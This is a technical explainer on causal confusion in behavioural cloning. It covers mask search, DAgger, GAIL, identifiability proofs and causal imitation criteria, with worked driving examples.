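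2. Give each state a disagreement score, which measures how much the action depends on the mask.
3. Select the states with the highest scores.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
5. Draw a mask from the current distribution and calculate the average error of its policy on the expert's answers.
6. Fit the weights again by linear regression, predicting the negative of the error from the mask.
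7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 N times, then output the most probable mask.

The disagreement score compares each policy with the mixture π_mix, which gives every action its average probability over all the masks:

```
D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X))
KL(p ‖ q) = sum over actions a of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a))
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. With base-2 logarithms, D(X) is the number of bits an observer would learn about the mask by watching the policy act once in state X. For continuous actions, where the network outputs one number, calculating D(X) also requires an assumption about the spread of actions around that number.

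In the braking example, a perfectly trained network would give these probabilities of braking. The first digit of each mask refers to the pedestrian and the second to the light.

| State | Mask 11 | Mask 10 | Mask 01 | Mask 00 | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, light off | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Clear road, light on | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Pedestrian, light on | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
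| Clear road, light off | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The two states ranked highest are the rare mixed cases, even though the score is computed without using the right answer. An empty road with the light off, by far the most common state in the recordings, ranks last.

Suppose the expert answers for the top two states, braking for the pedestrian and driving on when the road is clear. Masks 11 and 10 then have a cross-entropy of zero, mask 00 averages 1.7 bits and mask 01 averages 5.9. The regression on the negative errors gives the pedestrian a weight of 3.8 and the light a weight of −2.1, so the search chooses mask 10. The light's weight is negative only because including the light raises the error when the mask hides the pedestrian. This perfectly trained network ignores the light whenever the pedestrian input is unmasked. A real network trained on so few mixed cases would probably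 also make mistakes under mask 11.

The minus sign in step 6 is missing from the algorithm de Haan and colleagues printed. Their regression predicts the error itself, but the last line still selects the maximum. Following that version exactly would reverse the signs of both weights and choose 01, the mask with the largest error of the four. The minus sign also fits their derivation, which calls for a log-likelihood, because the cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood.

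The expert answers only once, in step 4. Testing another mask against the same answers takes only computing time, whereas in policy execution it takes another episode. De Haan and colleagues note in their workshop paper that evaluating every mask this way may be feasible, and with few inputs that would make the linear model unnecessary.

DAgger, an older method, queries the expert about the states a learner reaches and then retrains the policy on the answers. The main difference is that expert query uses the answers only to choose among policies that training has already produced. It should therefore need fewer answers than DAgger, which needs enough to teach the right behaviour, but it cannot repair a policy that is poor under every mask.

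A reviewer of the paper by de Haan and colleagues asked whether the wrong masks could lead to the same action and so go undetected. They can, to some extent. If the expert used four inputs, only one mask in 16 keeps all four. In a state where those masks lead to one action and all the rest lead to another, the disagreement score would be 0.34 bits, compared with 1 bit for a state that splits the masks evenly. The search might therefore pass over the state that reveals the right mask. If every mask led to the same wrong action, the score would be zero, but then no answer from the expert could tell the masks apart.

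Another reviewer doubted that people can answer such questions well. Putting a driver into an arbitrary state is difficult and may be dangerous, and a driver who sees only a description has to guess what they would do. De Haan and his co-authors acknowledge the danger, and offer policy execution for cases when nobody can question the expert. The same reviewer also worried about running a learner's policies. That concern applies to expert query too, because step 1 runs those policies to collect states.

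### Learning which masks to try first

Both searches begin with no preference among the masks. De Haan and colleagues also describe an alternative that uses the demonstrations to learn one. Instead of drawing masks uniformly during training, a second, smaller network learns a distribution q(G) over them at the same time as the policy learns to act. The method is a form of variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution that is too costly to calculate by adjusting a simpler one. Training maximises the average of three terms:

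```
log-probability of the expert's actions under π_G  +  log p(G)  +  entropy of q
```

The first term favours masks that predict the demonstrations well. The second is a prior, a preference that the experimenter states in advance. The entropy stops q from settling on a single mask too early. The smaller network maps a random vector U to a probability for each input. This lets q express that certain inputs belong together, because inputs that respond to U in the same way tend to enter the mask together. Another network is trained to reconstruct U from the mask, which keeps the mask dependent on U.

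The prior should favour graphs with few causes, but the printed formula favours graphs with many. It makes p(G) proportional to the exponential of the number of ones, so with three inputs, the mask 111 starts out about 20 times as probable as 000. A minus sign in the exponent would give the preference described in the text.

Either search then starts from the learned distribution. In the workshop version, de Haan and colleagues add log q(G) to the score of each mask before the regression. A mask that predicts the demonstrations poorly therefore starts with a lower score, but good results in the experiments can make up for it.

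However, a good fit to the demonstrations is weak evidence about causes. Giving a policy more inputs can never make its best possible prediction worse, so fit alone favours keeping every input. In MountainCar, the distribution learned from fit alone ranked 111 first and the true mask, 110, second. Adding the preference for few causes put the true mask first. Such a preference can remove inputs that add little to the prediction, but it cannot choose between masks of the same size, such as the one that keeps only the pedestrian and the one that keeps only the brake light.

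## Did mask search find the true causes in its first tests?

Mask search found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, the two tasks where De Haan and colleagues could compare the final mask with known causes. They ran it on the confounded versions of all five tasks, in which the observation includes the expert's previous action. In Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, nobody knew the correct mask, so the evidence is the score and, for Pong, a set of pictures.

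The true causes were known in the small tasks because the researchers had trained the experts themselves. In the code that de Haan and colleagues released for MountainCar, the expert network receives only the position and velocity, so the previous action cannot have influenced it. Of Hopper's 14 inputs, eleven describe the robot's body and three give the previous action, one for each motor, so only one of its 16,384 masks is correct. A correct mask here keeps the inputs the expert received, which is a slightly looser standard than keeping the inputs it used, because a network can receive an input and hardly respond to it.

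### Rewards after tens of experiments

With policy execution, the search needed only tens of episodes on both small tasks to choose a policy that earned nearly as much reward as one cloned from the original observations. MountainCar is a weak test of the search's efficiency, because 20 episodes, the default in the released code, are enough to try each of the eight masks twice. Hopper is a better test, since even 100 episodes would cover less than 1 per cent of its masks.

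Training the network with a learned distribution over masks, instead of a uniform one, helped the search early on in MountainCar but gave no lasting advantage in Hopper. De Haan and his co-authors concluded that the choice matters little, and they left the learned distribution out of the Atari tests because it is hard to train with many inputs. A reviewer of their paper disagreed, citing plots where the learned distribution led to clearly higher rewards. The reviewer also asked why the Hopper results varied so much. Given that variation, small differences in Hopper deserve little weight.

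Expert query also found the correct mask in both tasks after a small number of queries, but it closed only part of the reward gap between the confounded and original versions. Policy execution reached higher final rewards. This is puzzling because two searches that choose the same mask for the same network produce the same policy. The averages may include runs in which the search had not yet settled on the right mask. In a separate MountainCar comparison, the difference was small: policy execution scored −137 after 30 episodes, and expert query scored −140 after 20 queries. The car loses one point per time step until it escapes the valley, so expert query's policy took about three steps longer to escape.

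For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, then searched over masks for those numbers. Compression lowered the reward somewhat, so the fair target is a policy cloned from compressed images without the planted symbol. Policy execution matched that target in Pong and UpNDown. In Enduro, it improved on the confounded policy but fell short of the target.

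Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games. The 2019 paper suggests that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for example, many paddle movements make no difference to the score, while a few just before the ball arrives decide the point. An average over the expert's answers ignores this difference. The failure also limits what we can learn about causes from the Atari scores, since policy execution selected those masks for their returns rather than their agreement with the expert.

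Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) had less success when they reimplemented the method for Atari in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They wrote their own version because the released code covers only MountainCar. On six confounded games, 100 episodes of policy execution improved the rewards only slightly, and on most of them the rewards stayed below those of their own method, which does not interact with the environment. Their setup differed from the original in that their policies received one frame at a time instead of two, their demonstrations came from a different set of trained players, and they trained the image encoder differently. Still, the result suggests that the Atari gains of 2019 depend on details of the setup.

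### What the Pong pictures can show

A mask over 30 compressed numbers is hard to interpret, because nobody has labelled the numbers. De Haan and colleagues therefore turned the Pong mask back into pictures:

1. Encode a frame of the game as 30 numbers.
2. Keep the numbers that the mask marks as causes.
3. Replace each of the others with a random draw from the encoder's prior, the distribution it assumes before seeing any image.
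4. Decode the result into a new picture, and repeat with new draws.

The ball and paddles stayed the same from picture to picture, while the digit showing the previous action changed into other digits or became unreadable. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a random mask that discarded the same number of inputs, the ball and paddles changed a great deal. Their stability under the chosen mask was therefore not a side effect of how the decoder generates images.

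The pictures let a person who knows Pong check the mask without knowing what any of the 30 numbers means. If the search had discarded the ball's position, the ball would have moved in the pictures. Few other ways of training an imitator offer this useful kind of interpretability, because most spread the choice of inputs across the weights of a network.

The check is better at detecting missing causes than unnecessary inputs. If a mask discarded only the numbers that encode the digit and kept everything else, including several that the expert ignored, the ball and paddles would stay still and the digit would change, exactly as in the published pictures. The decoder may also draw some information, such as a small shift of the ball between frames, too faintly for anyone to notice. Although the pictures show which information reaches the policy, they do not show how the policy uses it or whether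 the expert used it too.

### Could interaction do the job without a causal graph?

De Haan and colleagues compared mask search with dropout, DAgger and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Dropout helped in MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown but not in Pong or Enduro. In MountainCar and Hopper, it did clearly worse than mask search.

GAIL trains a second network to tell the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. The imitator practises in the environment and is rewarded when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. GAIL's training curves on the original and confounded versions of Hopper did not differ significantly, so the planted input did not visibly harm its performance. One reviewer suggested that this was because an imitator that relies on the wrong cause drifts into states the expert would not visit, and the second network detects the difference.

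| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Cost in MountainCar | Cost in Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search by policy execution | Episodes with returns | Tens of episodes | Tens of episodes |
| Mask search by expert query | Episodes and expert answers | About 20 queries | A small number of queries |
| DAgger | Episodes and expert answers | Hundreds of queries | Tens of thousands of queries |
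| GAIL | Episodes without returns | Not tested | About 1,500 episodes |

These figures show how much interaction each method needed to reach good rewards, but the methods did not all end at the same level. After its 1,500 episodes, GAIL did better in Hopper than mask search by expert query, but it never rose above chance in the Atari games in the 2019 tests. Park, Seo and colleagues also found that GAIL scored almost nothing in most of their confounded games after 20 million steps of play.

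GAIL in Hopper and DAgger in both small tasks overcame the planted input without identifying it, which supports the objection that an imitator does not need a causal graph. Spencer and colleagues argue for this objection in detail. They attribute the imitator's failures to inputs that feed its mistakes back to it. Such mistakes are rare in the demonstrations but common in the imitator's own episodes.

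In the earlier braking example, a car that follows the brake light never brakes, so the light stays off for all 20 frames of each encounter with a pedestrian. With DAgger, the expert labels those frames "brake". After retraining on enough of them, the car can no longer predict the expert's label from the light.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes a similar effect in a simple choice among K options, where the imitator must infer the situation from feedback. When plain cloning fails, the imitator keeps repeating its first choice despite feedback that it is wrong, and matches the expert in only one episode out of K. Methods that train on the imitator's own behaviour treat past choices as the imitator's, so they can learn that these are not evidence of what the expert would do.

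Spencer and colleagues go further and argue that interaction may be enough even without new answers from the expert. They distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- In the easy case, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and enough demonstrations bring its error to zero.
- In the hard case, the network cannot represent the expert, and the imitator reaches states the expert never visited. Only further help from the expert can then prevent errors from compounding.
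- In between is a "Goldilocks" case, in which the network is imperfect but the expert has visited every state the imitator will reach, if only rarely.

For the Goldilocks case, they propose running the imitator in a simulator and giving each recorded frame a new weight:

```
weight of a state = how often the imitator visits it / how often the expert visited it
```

The invented braking data show why this can work. In the expert's recordings, one frame in 200 has a pedestrian and the light off. A car that follows the light meets this combination in 20 frames out of 200, if pedestrians come and go as before, so the frame gets a weight of 20. Frames with the light on get a weight of zero, because this car never turns the light on. The error of the rule "brake if the light is on" rises from 1 per cent on the original recordings to 10 per cent on the reweighted ones, while the rule "brake for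 the pedestrian" still has no error.

The largest of these ratios, C, also limits how badly plain cloning can fail. If the policy errs with probability ε on the recordings, the expected number of errors in an episode of T steps is at most TCε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and C = 20, the limit is 20 errors instead of 100. If the weights are exact and the policy's error on the reweighted recordings is at most ε, the limit is Tε, or one error. In the proof, errors in estimating the weights add to this limit.

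This argument is strong, but a variation on the braking data shows where knowing the causes helps. Suppose the light came on in the same frame in which the driver began to brake. The recordings would then contain no frame with a pedestrian and the light off, so the ratio would be infinite and reweighting could not help. Mask search still could, because under the mask that hides the light, the network would learn from 20 frames with a pedestrian and 180 without, and running that policy would show that it brakes when it should. This advantage requires an input that the mask can remove without removing a cause.

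Spencer and colleagues accept that querying the expert to choose a mask can take far fewer samples than DAgger. The comparison with GAIL is less even, because policy execution receives the true return of each episode and GAIL does not. A reviewer asked de Haan and colleagues for a fairer comparison of the two. Where nobody can measure the return, GAIL can still be used but policy execution can't, so it is irrelevant that policy execution needs tens of episodes and GAIL needs 1,500.

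The mask also shows which inputs the policy cannot use. A policy trained with GAIL or DAgger still receives the brake light and may depend on it in some state that never came up in training, for example if the light develops a fault. Someone who has to predict how the policy will behave after the environment changes should probably care about this, though someone who only wants a high reward in a familiar environment may not.

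Spencer and colleagues also question whether these tasks needed a remedy. They trained clones more thoroughly, using 25 recorded episodes from each expert, and then added the previous action to the observation.

| Task | Expert | Cloned | Cloned with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 ± 111 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
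| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |

In Spencer and colleagues' MountainCar test, including the previous action in the input did not harm the cloned policy, which earned more than the −137 that mask search reached in its 30-episode test. Differences in data and training explain much of this. Spencer and colleagues used 25 episodes of about 100 steps, or about 2,500 examples, and trained for 100,000 steps. The code from de Haan and colleagues uses 300 examples by default and trains the plain policy for 5,000 steps. So it looks like more data and training can fix the original MountainCar failure, as Spencer and colleagues predicted.

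The rerun by Spencer and colleagues does not show whether including the previous action harms cloning in Hopper, because their table for that test omits it. They did clone Hopper successfully from ordinary observations, with a reward of 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. Their expert was different from the one used by de Haan and colleagues, whose first preprint plots Hopper rewards on a scale marked only up to 1,500, for demonstration sets of 100 to 300,000 examples. In the rerun's tests on Walker2d and Ant, two other simulated walking robots, including the previous action lowered the average reward by 17 and 13 per cent, but the spreads are too wide to be sure of either drop.

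### A planted nuisance and an artificial expert

The previous action can't always be kept out of the observation, though a reviewer asked whether the lesson was simply to leave it out. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a policy can often work out the previous action from a series of past observations, even when it isn't supplied. In the paper's tests, past actions predicted the next action better for cloned policies than for the experts, as one would expect if the clones were copying their own past actions.

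Nuisance variables also occur in single images. Park, Seo and colleagues cloned a policy from ordinary Pong images and found that it relied on the displayed score. This policy played poorly whether or not the score was visible, but a policy trained with the score hidden played well in both conditions.

However, a planted nuisance is easier to remove than many natural ones. In MountainCar it has its own input, so hiding it removes nothing the policy needs. With camera images, the same differences between frames may reveal both the car's speed, which the driver needs, and the previous action. If so, a mask over whole frames can't remove the previous action and keep the speed. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their solution only in simple synthetic settings designed to imitate the natural problem.

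The artificial experts made the tests easier too. Experimenters can query a trained network any number of times, in any state they choose, while a human expert would get tired. Human drivers may also notice things the camera misses, and a reviewer warned that the expert and the imitator may not represent the state in the same way. A person also has no code to consult, so nobody could confirm a mask by looking up the expert's inputs, as de Haan and colleagues did in MountainCar.

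## When does an experiment identify the true causes?

When the expert is human, we can be confident in the mask only if the experiment supports it and we can argue that a wrong mask would have produced different results. De Haan and colleagues prove that knowing all of the expert's responses is enough to determine which inputs are causes. Their searches collect much less information, so an experiment can produce a policy that works and still identify the wrong inputs as causes.

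### A proof from complete responses

Their Proposition 1 compares two models of the expert's action. One is the expert's true model, which has a causal graph G* and a function that turns the causes into an action. The other is the learner's model, with a graph Ĝ and a function of its own. In both graphs, the previous state and action Z influence the inputs, and only the inputs influence the action A. The claim is:

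```
if    p(A | do(X)) is the same in both models for every action and every setting of X,
and   the learner's model is faithful,
then  Ĝ = G*
```

The proof takes four steps.

1. Setting all the inputs from outside cuts the arrows from Z to the inputs. The only arrows left run from inputs to A.
2. If Xᵢ has no arrow to A, then changing Xᵢ while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the probabilities of the actions.
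3. If Xᵢ has an arrow to A, faithfulness guarantees that the action depends on Xᵢ, so some change in Xᵢ does change those probabilities.
4. The responses therefore show which inputs have arrows. Both models give the same responses, so they have the same arrows into A, and the graphs have no other arrows in which they could differ.

The car's pedestrian detector and brake light can be set in four combinations. The expert brakes only in the two with a pedestrian. Switching the light doesn't change whether the expert brakes, so only the pedestrian has an arrow to braking. The method also works for the lane offset, where the test on recordings failed, because the experimenter sets the offset and the history no longer determines it.

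The proof makes four assumptions:

- Each input is a separate variable. If one number mixed the pedestrian with the brake light, it would have an arrow to the action, but knowing this would not help anyone remove the light.
- Only the recorded inputs influence the action. The expert has no other source of information.
- Every arrow makes a visible difference, and effects do not cancel out.
- The experimenter knows the expert's response to every setting of the inputs, including settings that never occur on the road.

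The proposition as printed assumes faithfulness only for the learner, but step 3 also needs it for the expert. If an arrow in the expert's graph had no effect on the responses, a learner without that arrow would still match them perfectly.

In another respect, faithfulness is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. The proof requires only that every arrow changes the response in at least one setting. Suppose an expert brakes when exactly one of two warning lamps is on. Faithfulness fails here even if the experimenter sets each lamp by tossing a coin, but the full set of responses still shows that switching either lamp while leaving the other alone always changes the action.

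Learning the expert's response to every setting of the inputs takes a huge number of questions. Thirty inputs that are each on or off have more than a billion settings, as many as there are masks. Starting from one situation and changing one input at a time takes only 31 questions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, any change in the answer proves that the changed input is a cause.

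An unchanged answer proves much less than a changed one. Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians only when the car is moving, and the experimenter starts with a stationary car on an empty road. Neither adding a pedestrian alone nor setting the car in motion alone makes the driver brake, so an experimenter who tests these changes one at a time would miss both causes.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that a model must have the correct graph to get p(A | do(X)) right. This conclusion depends largely on ruling out arrows that have no effect. In the braking example, the perfectly trained network doesn't use the light under mask 11, so it would drive as well as it does under mask 10. A robust policy needs the right responses, which it can sometimes produce even when its mask includes an unnecessary input.

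### Experiments on the expert, the network and the reward

The proof concerns experiments on the expert. In a driving simulator, for example, an experimenter could switch the brake light on and off without changing the road, and record what the driver does. The result would not depend on any trained network or choice of reward.

Expert query is only a partial version of this experiment, because the states come from running the masked policies and the experimenter does not set each input separately. The expert's answers are also used to score the policies, so the right mask can score poorly if its policy is badly trained.

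Masking is an experiment on the cloned network. If masking the brake light changes the network's predictions, the network was using the light. The result doesn't show what the driver in the recordings used, because the driver never saw the mask.

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise for a model that predicts how objects in a video will move. During training, the researchers hide the recent history of some objects, and the model has to infer it from the other objects. They describe the masking as an intervention on what the predictor can observe, which leaves the process that produced the data unchanged. If a ball is hidden from the model, the other balls in the video still bounce off it.

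Nam and colleagues define a hidden object's influence neighbourhood as a smallest set of visible variables from which the model can predict the object as well as it could from all the visible variables. The set may include effects of the object, such as a second ball that a hidden ball has just struck, or variables that share an unseen cause with the object. Nam and colleagues therefore do not treat the set as an estimate of the object's causes.

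The same reasoning applies to a mask-conditioned policy. When the mask hides the pedestrian, the brake light becomes the best remaining predictor of braking, although it is an effect of braking. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Every prediction of a perfectly trained masked policy is at the level of seeing, because it is a conditional probability in the recordings. Reaching the level of doing requires questioning the expert or letting a policy act.

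Inputs chosen for prediction can still be useful. Nam and colleagues tested their model on questions about videos of colliding objects. Hiding four of its seven object representations during training raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.68 to 68.81 per cent. With a different image encoder, hiding four lowered accuracy from 41.10 to 34.06 per cent. Nam and colleagues did not check the neighbourhoods against known causal graphs, so the gain is evidence of better prediction and does not show that the model found causes.

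Running a masked policy for reward changes the world by replacing the driver with the policy. The experimenter measures the average return of π_G, which depends on the reward, how well the network learned to act under that mask, and the test conditions. The expert's responses affect this return only through the demonstrations that trained the network.

The results can diverge widely. In an invented example, a bus company trains a network to imitate a driver who brakes for pedestrians and flashes the headlights at colleagues in other buses. The network receives a camera image that is poor at night, the state of a brake light, and a radar reading that the driver never had.

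| Input | Does the driver respond to it? | Does the cloned network respond to it? | Does access to it raise the return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the camera image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague's bus in the camera image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brake light | No | Yes | No |
| Radar reading | No | Yes | Yes |

Predicting this driver's actions requires accounting for the pedestrian and the colleague's bus, whereas building a safe bus requires accounting for the pedestrian and the radar, even though the radar never influenced any recorded action.

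### Inputs that the experiments cannot tell apart

Suppose a car has two pedestrian sensors that agree in every state the policies reach, and the expert uses only the first. A perfectly trained network answers queries about these states correctly under masks 10, 01 and 11, so all three have zero error. Mask 00 predicts braking with probability 0.10, which gives an error of 1.74 bits if half the queries show a pedestrian. Regression over the four masks gives both sensors a weight of 0.87, so the search keeps both.

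More queries of the same kind would not change this. The disagreement score cannot help either, because all the masks that use a sensor lead to the same action. The two sensors disagree in some of the settings that Proposition 1 covers, but the search never reaches them. If the second sensor later fails, mask 10 still works, but training does not determine what the network will do under mask 11, because the sensors never disagreed in the training data.

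The remedy is to make the two signals differ on purpose, for example by showing the driver a simulated scene with only one of them. This is impossible when one signal follows from the other by definition, as with speed in kilometres per hour and speed in miles per hour. The choice between them then makes no practical difference unless one instrument can fail without the other.

Suppose a bus driver flashes the headlights at a colleague's bus. The colleague's bus is a cause of the driver's actions but makes no difference to the return, so policy execution keeps or drops it as a cause by chance. Asking the driver two questions, what they would do with the other bus there and what they would do without it, would reveal that it is a cause.

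Several masks can also earn the same return even though their policies behave differently. A driver might keep a fixed distance from the left edge of the lane, while a policy given only the right edge could learn to keep a fixed distance from that edge. Where the lane widens, the driver and the policy steer differently, but both stay on the road and earn 100. If a policy given both edges also earns 100 and one given neither earns 0, each edge gets a weight of 50, and the search keeps both.

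The search's records would show this tie, because three masks have the same return. Running more episodes would not show which edge the driver used, but questions about the places where the lane widens would.

The tests in MountainCar could not reveal the difference between the inputs that cause the expert's actions and the inputs that yield high return. The car needs its position and velocity to escape the valley, and the expert received these same two inputs, so searching for either set should give the same answer.

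### When the expert knew something unrecorded

So far, the recordings have included everything the expert used. Suppose instead that a driver also brakes when the car ahead brakes, but the recordings omit that car's tail light. The light is on in 10 per cent of frames, independently of pedestrians.

Randomising the recorded inputs still correctly identifies the pedestrian as a cause, because the driver brakes with probability 1 when the experimenter adds a pedestrian and 0.10 otherwise. But a policy that copies these probabilities brakes at random in a tenth of the frames without a pedestrian. It also brakes only one time in ten when the car ahead brakes and there is no pedestrian. The policy is therefore dangerous even though the mask contains the right recorded input.

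The tail light is a hidden confounder because it influences both the driver's action and the outcome. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an extreme example, based on drone footage of a motorway that does not show tail lights. Each variable is 0 or 1, S is the recorded traffic situation, and U is an unrecorded coin toss. The xor of two values is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

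```
L = S xor U            tail light, unrecorded
A = not (S xor L)      driver's action
Y = A xor S xor L      reward
```

The driver always earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, however, the action is unrelated to S, because substituting the first line into the second gives A = not U. A clone can therefore only choose its action at random, and it earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy whose only input is S.

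An experiment on the driver would also fail in this example. The driver uses S directly, but changing S also changes the tail light, and the two effects on the action cancel exactly. An experimenter who randomised S would therefore see no change in the action. To detect the direct effect, the experimenter would have to hold the tail light fixed while changing S, which is hard without knowing that the light matters.

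In general, an experiment on the recorded inputs measures their total effect on the expert, including any effect that passes through unrecorded variables. For example, a driver may react to the horn if an experimenter puts a real car behind them, but may not notice a car added to a silent simulation. The two experiments could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the car behind is a cause.

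The experimenter can detect some hidden confounders by comparing recorded behaviour with randomised behaviour. If p(A | X) differs from p(A | do(X)), something unrecorded influences both the inputs and the action. In the example with the pedestrian and the tail light, the two distributions agree because the light is independent of pedestrians, and the driver seems to brake at random on a clear road. A shortfall in return that persists with ample data and a well-trained policy would be a warning sign, but a poor choice of mask could also cause it.

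### Which inputs to copy from when the diagram is known

De Haan and colleagues assume that the expert and the imitator observe the same things, and that nobody knows the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues study the case where the graph is known but the imitator may lack some of the expert's information. They call the expert's reward imitable if the imitator can use the recordings to compute a policy that earns the same reward in every possible world with that graph.

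Ordinary cloning passes this test when the imitator observes all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden variable influences both the action and anything else. The clone then replaces the expert's function with one that has the same probabilities. Nothing else changes, so the rewards have the same distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a sequence of actions. Both results assume that the imitator knows the probabilities exactly, so neither solves the problem of scarce data.

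Imitability differs from being able to calculate a policy's reward. If nobody has recorded the reward, the data cannot determine how much reward a policy will get, but a clone with all the expert's information will still get as much as the expert. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues describe a graph in which an analyst with recorded rewards could calculate the effect of every policy, but no policy matches the expert.

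An imitator that lacks some of the expert's information can look for a substitute. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns, which the imitator cannot hear. The cars in front, behind and to the side together determine whether a horn sounds. An imitator that sees all three can match the driver's reward of 1, but without a side camera, no policy averages more than 0.5. The imitator therefore has to use the cars even if the driver only listened for the horn.

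For a single action, Zhang and colleagues give a test called the π-backdoor criterion:

1. Choose a set S of recorded inputs that are available before the action.
2. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action.
3. Check whether the action is now independent of the reward given S.

After step 2, any remaining link between the action and the reward runs through causes that they share. If S blocks all such links, replacing the expert with an imitator can change the reward only by changing the joint distribution of S and the action. An imitator that follows p(A | S) reproduces this distribution. The three cars block every link in the horn example, but in the tail-light example the link A ← L → Y stays open no matter which recorded inputs the imitator uses. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's reward is imitable exactly when some set passes the test.

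Sequences of actions need a further step, because an early mistake can change what later inputs mean. For example, a delivery driver hears on the radio which of two motorway exits will be closed, but the recordings omit the radio. The driver moves into the lane on the side of the open exit (A₁) and later, looking only at the lane, takes the exit on that side (A₂). A barrier across the closed exit comes into view between the two actions. The reward Y is 1 if the van takes the open exit, and each exit is closed half the time.

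```
closure plan  ──►  A1 (choose lane)  ──►  lane  ──►  A2 (choose exit)  ──►  Y
closure plan  ──►  barrier  ─────────────────────────────────────────►  Y
```

The expert always earns 1. The imitator has to guess A₁ because it sees nothing that predicts the closure. If it then chooses A₂ based on the lane, it follows its own guess and earns 0.5 on average. If it chooses A₂ based on the barrier, it earns 1, because the recorded driver always took the exit without the barrier.

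An experiment on the driver would correctly find that the lane causes A₂ and the barrier does not, but the lane is still the wrong input for the imitator to use. Using the true causes is safe when the imitator observes all of them at every action, and here it does not observe the radio at A₁.

The sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues finds the right choice by working backwards:

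1. Start with the last action, A₂. Delete its outgoing arrow and look for inputs that make it independent of the reward. The only remaining link runs from A₂ back through the lane, A₁ and the closure plan, then forward through the barrier to Y. Either the lane or the barrier blocks it.
2. Redraw the graph as it will be when the imitator chooses A₂, with arrows into A₂ only from the chosen inputs.
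3. Turn to A₁. It passes if the same independence test succeeds in the redrawn graph, or if A₁ no longer affects the reward at all.

If the imitator copies A₂ from the barrier, A₁ affects only the lane, which no longer influences the exit, so A₁ passes. If it copies A₂ from the lane, A₁ still affects the reward, and the link through the closure plan stays open because the barrier is not yet visible, so A₁ fails. If the barrier came into view only after A₂, no choice would pass.

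Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is both sufficient and necessary. If suitable inputs exist for every action, copying p(Aᵢ | Sᵢ) matches the expert's reward. Otherwise, no policy matches it in every world with that diagram. Imitation may still succeed in the actual world when the criterion is not met, and Zhang and colleagues show that particular probabilities in the recordings can sometimes make it possible.

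The losses in these constructed examples are also much larger than in typical ones. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four small graphs. In one graph, the second action can repair a mistake in the first, as at the motorway exits. There, their criterion left an average gap of 0.04 per cent between the expert's reward and the imitator's. Copying from the wrong inputs left larger gaps, 0.27 per cent with the observed direct causes and 0.26 per cent with everything observed.

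The criterion takes the causal diagram as given. Kumor and colleagues list this as a main limitation, and the textbook treatment by Bareinboim and colleagues includes the diagram in the definition of the task. The method does not discover whether a tail light or a radio mattered. Someone has to specify this in the diagram first, and the guarantee applies only if the diagram is correct.

Recent work still has this requirement. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot, which affects the outcome. An imitator that uses the compass can learn associations that depend on the usual wind, and then turn into walls when the wind changes. The causal diagram shows that the imitator should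 ignore the compass, but only because the researchers included wind in the diagram.

Checking thousands of steps at once is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues apply the criterion to a short window of recent steps. This shortcut is correct only if influences last for a limited time and the causal structure stays the same from step to step.

A mask search could also exclude the compass if the wind during the search differed from the wind in the demonstrations. If the wind stayed the same, using the compass might raise the return, and the compass might stay in the mask.

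*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) takes another approach to hidden confounders. The policy uses past observations to recover some of what the expert knew, as a driver could infer from a shrinking gap that the car ahead is braking. Because past observations can also carry misleading correlations, Shao fits the policy with conditional moment restrictions, which require its average error to be zero given certain observed variables. This approach relies on its own assumptions about how the hidden variables behave.

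Some of the assumptions behind these methods are open to testing, but others depend on knowledge from outside the experiment.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | Can an experimenter test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each input carries one factor | Removing a nuisance may also remove a cause | Yes, in a simulator that can change one factor at a time |
| The expert's responses are known for every setting | Sensors that always agree look equally important, and some causes go unnoticed | Only in part, because the number of settings doubles with each input |
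| Effects do not cancel out | A true cause appears to have no effect | Yes, by changing inputs together and separately, unless one of the effects runs through something unrecorded |
| Every arrow in the learner's graph makes a difference | The mask contains inputs that the policy ignores | Yes, by changing each input to the trained policy |
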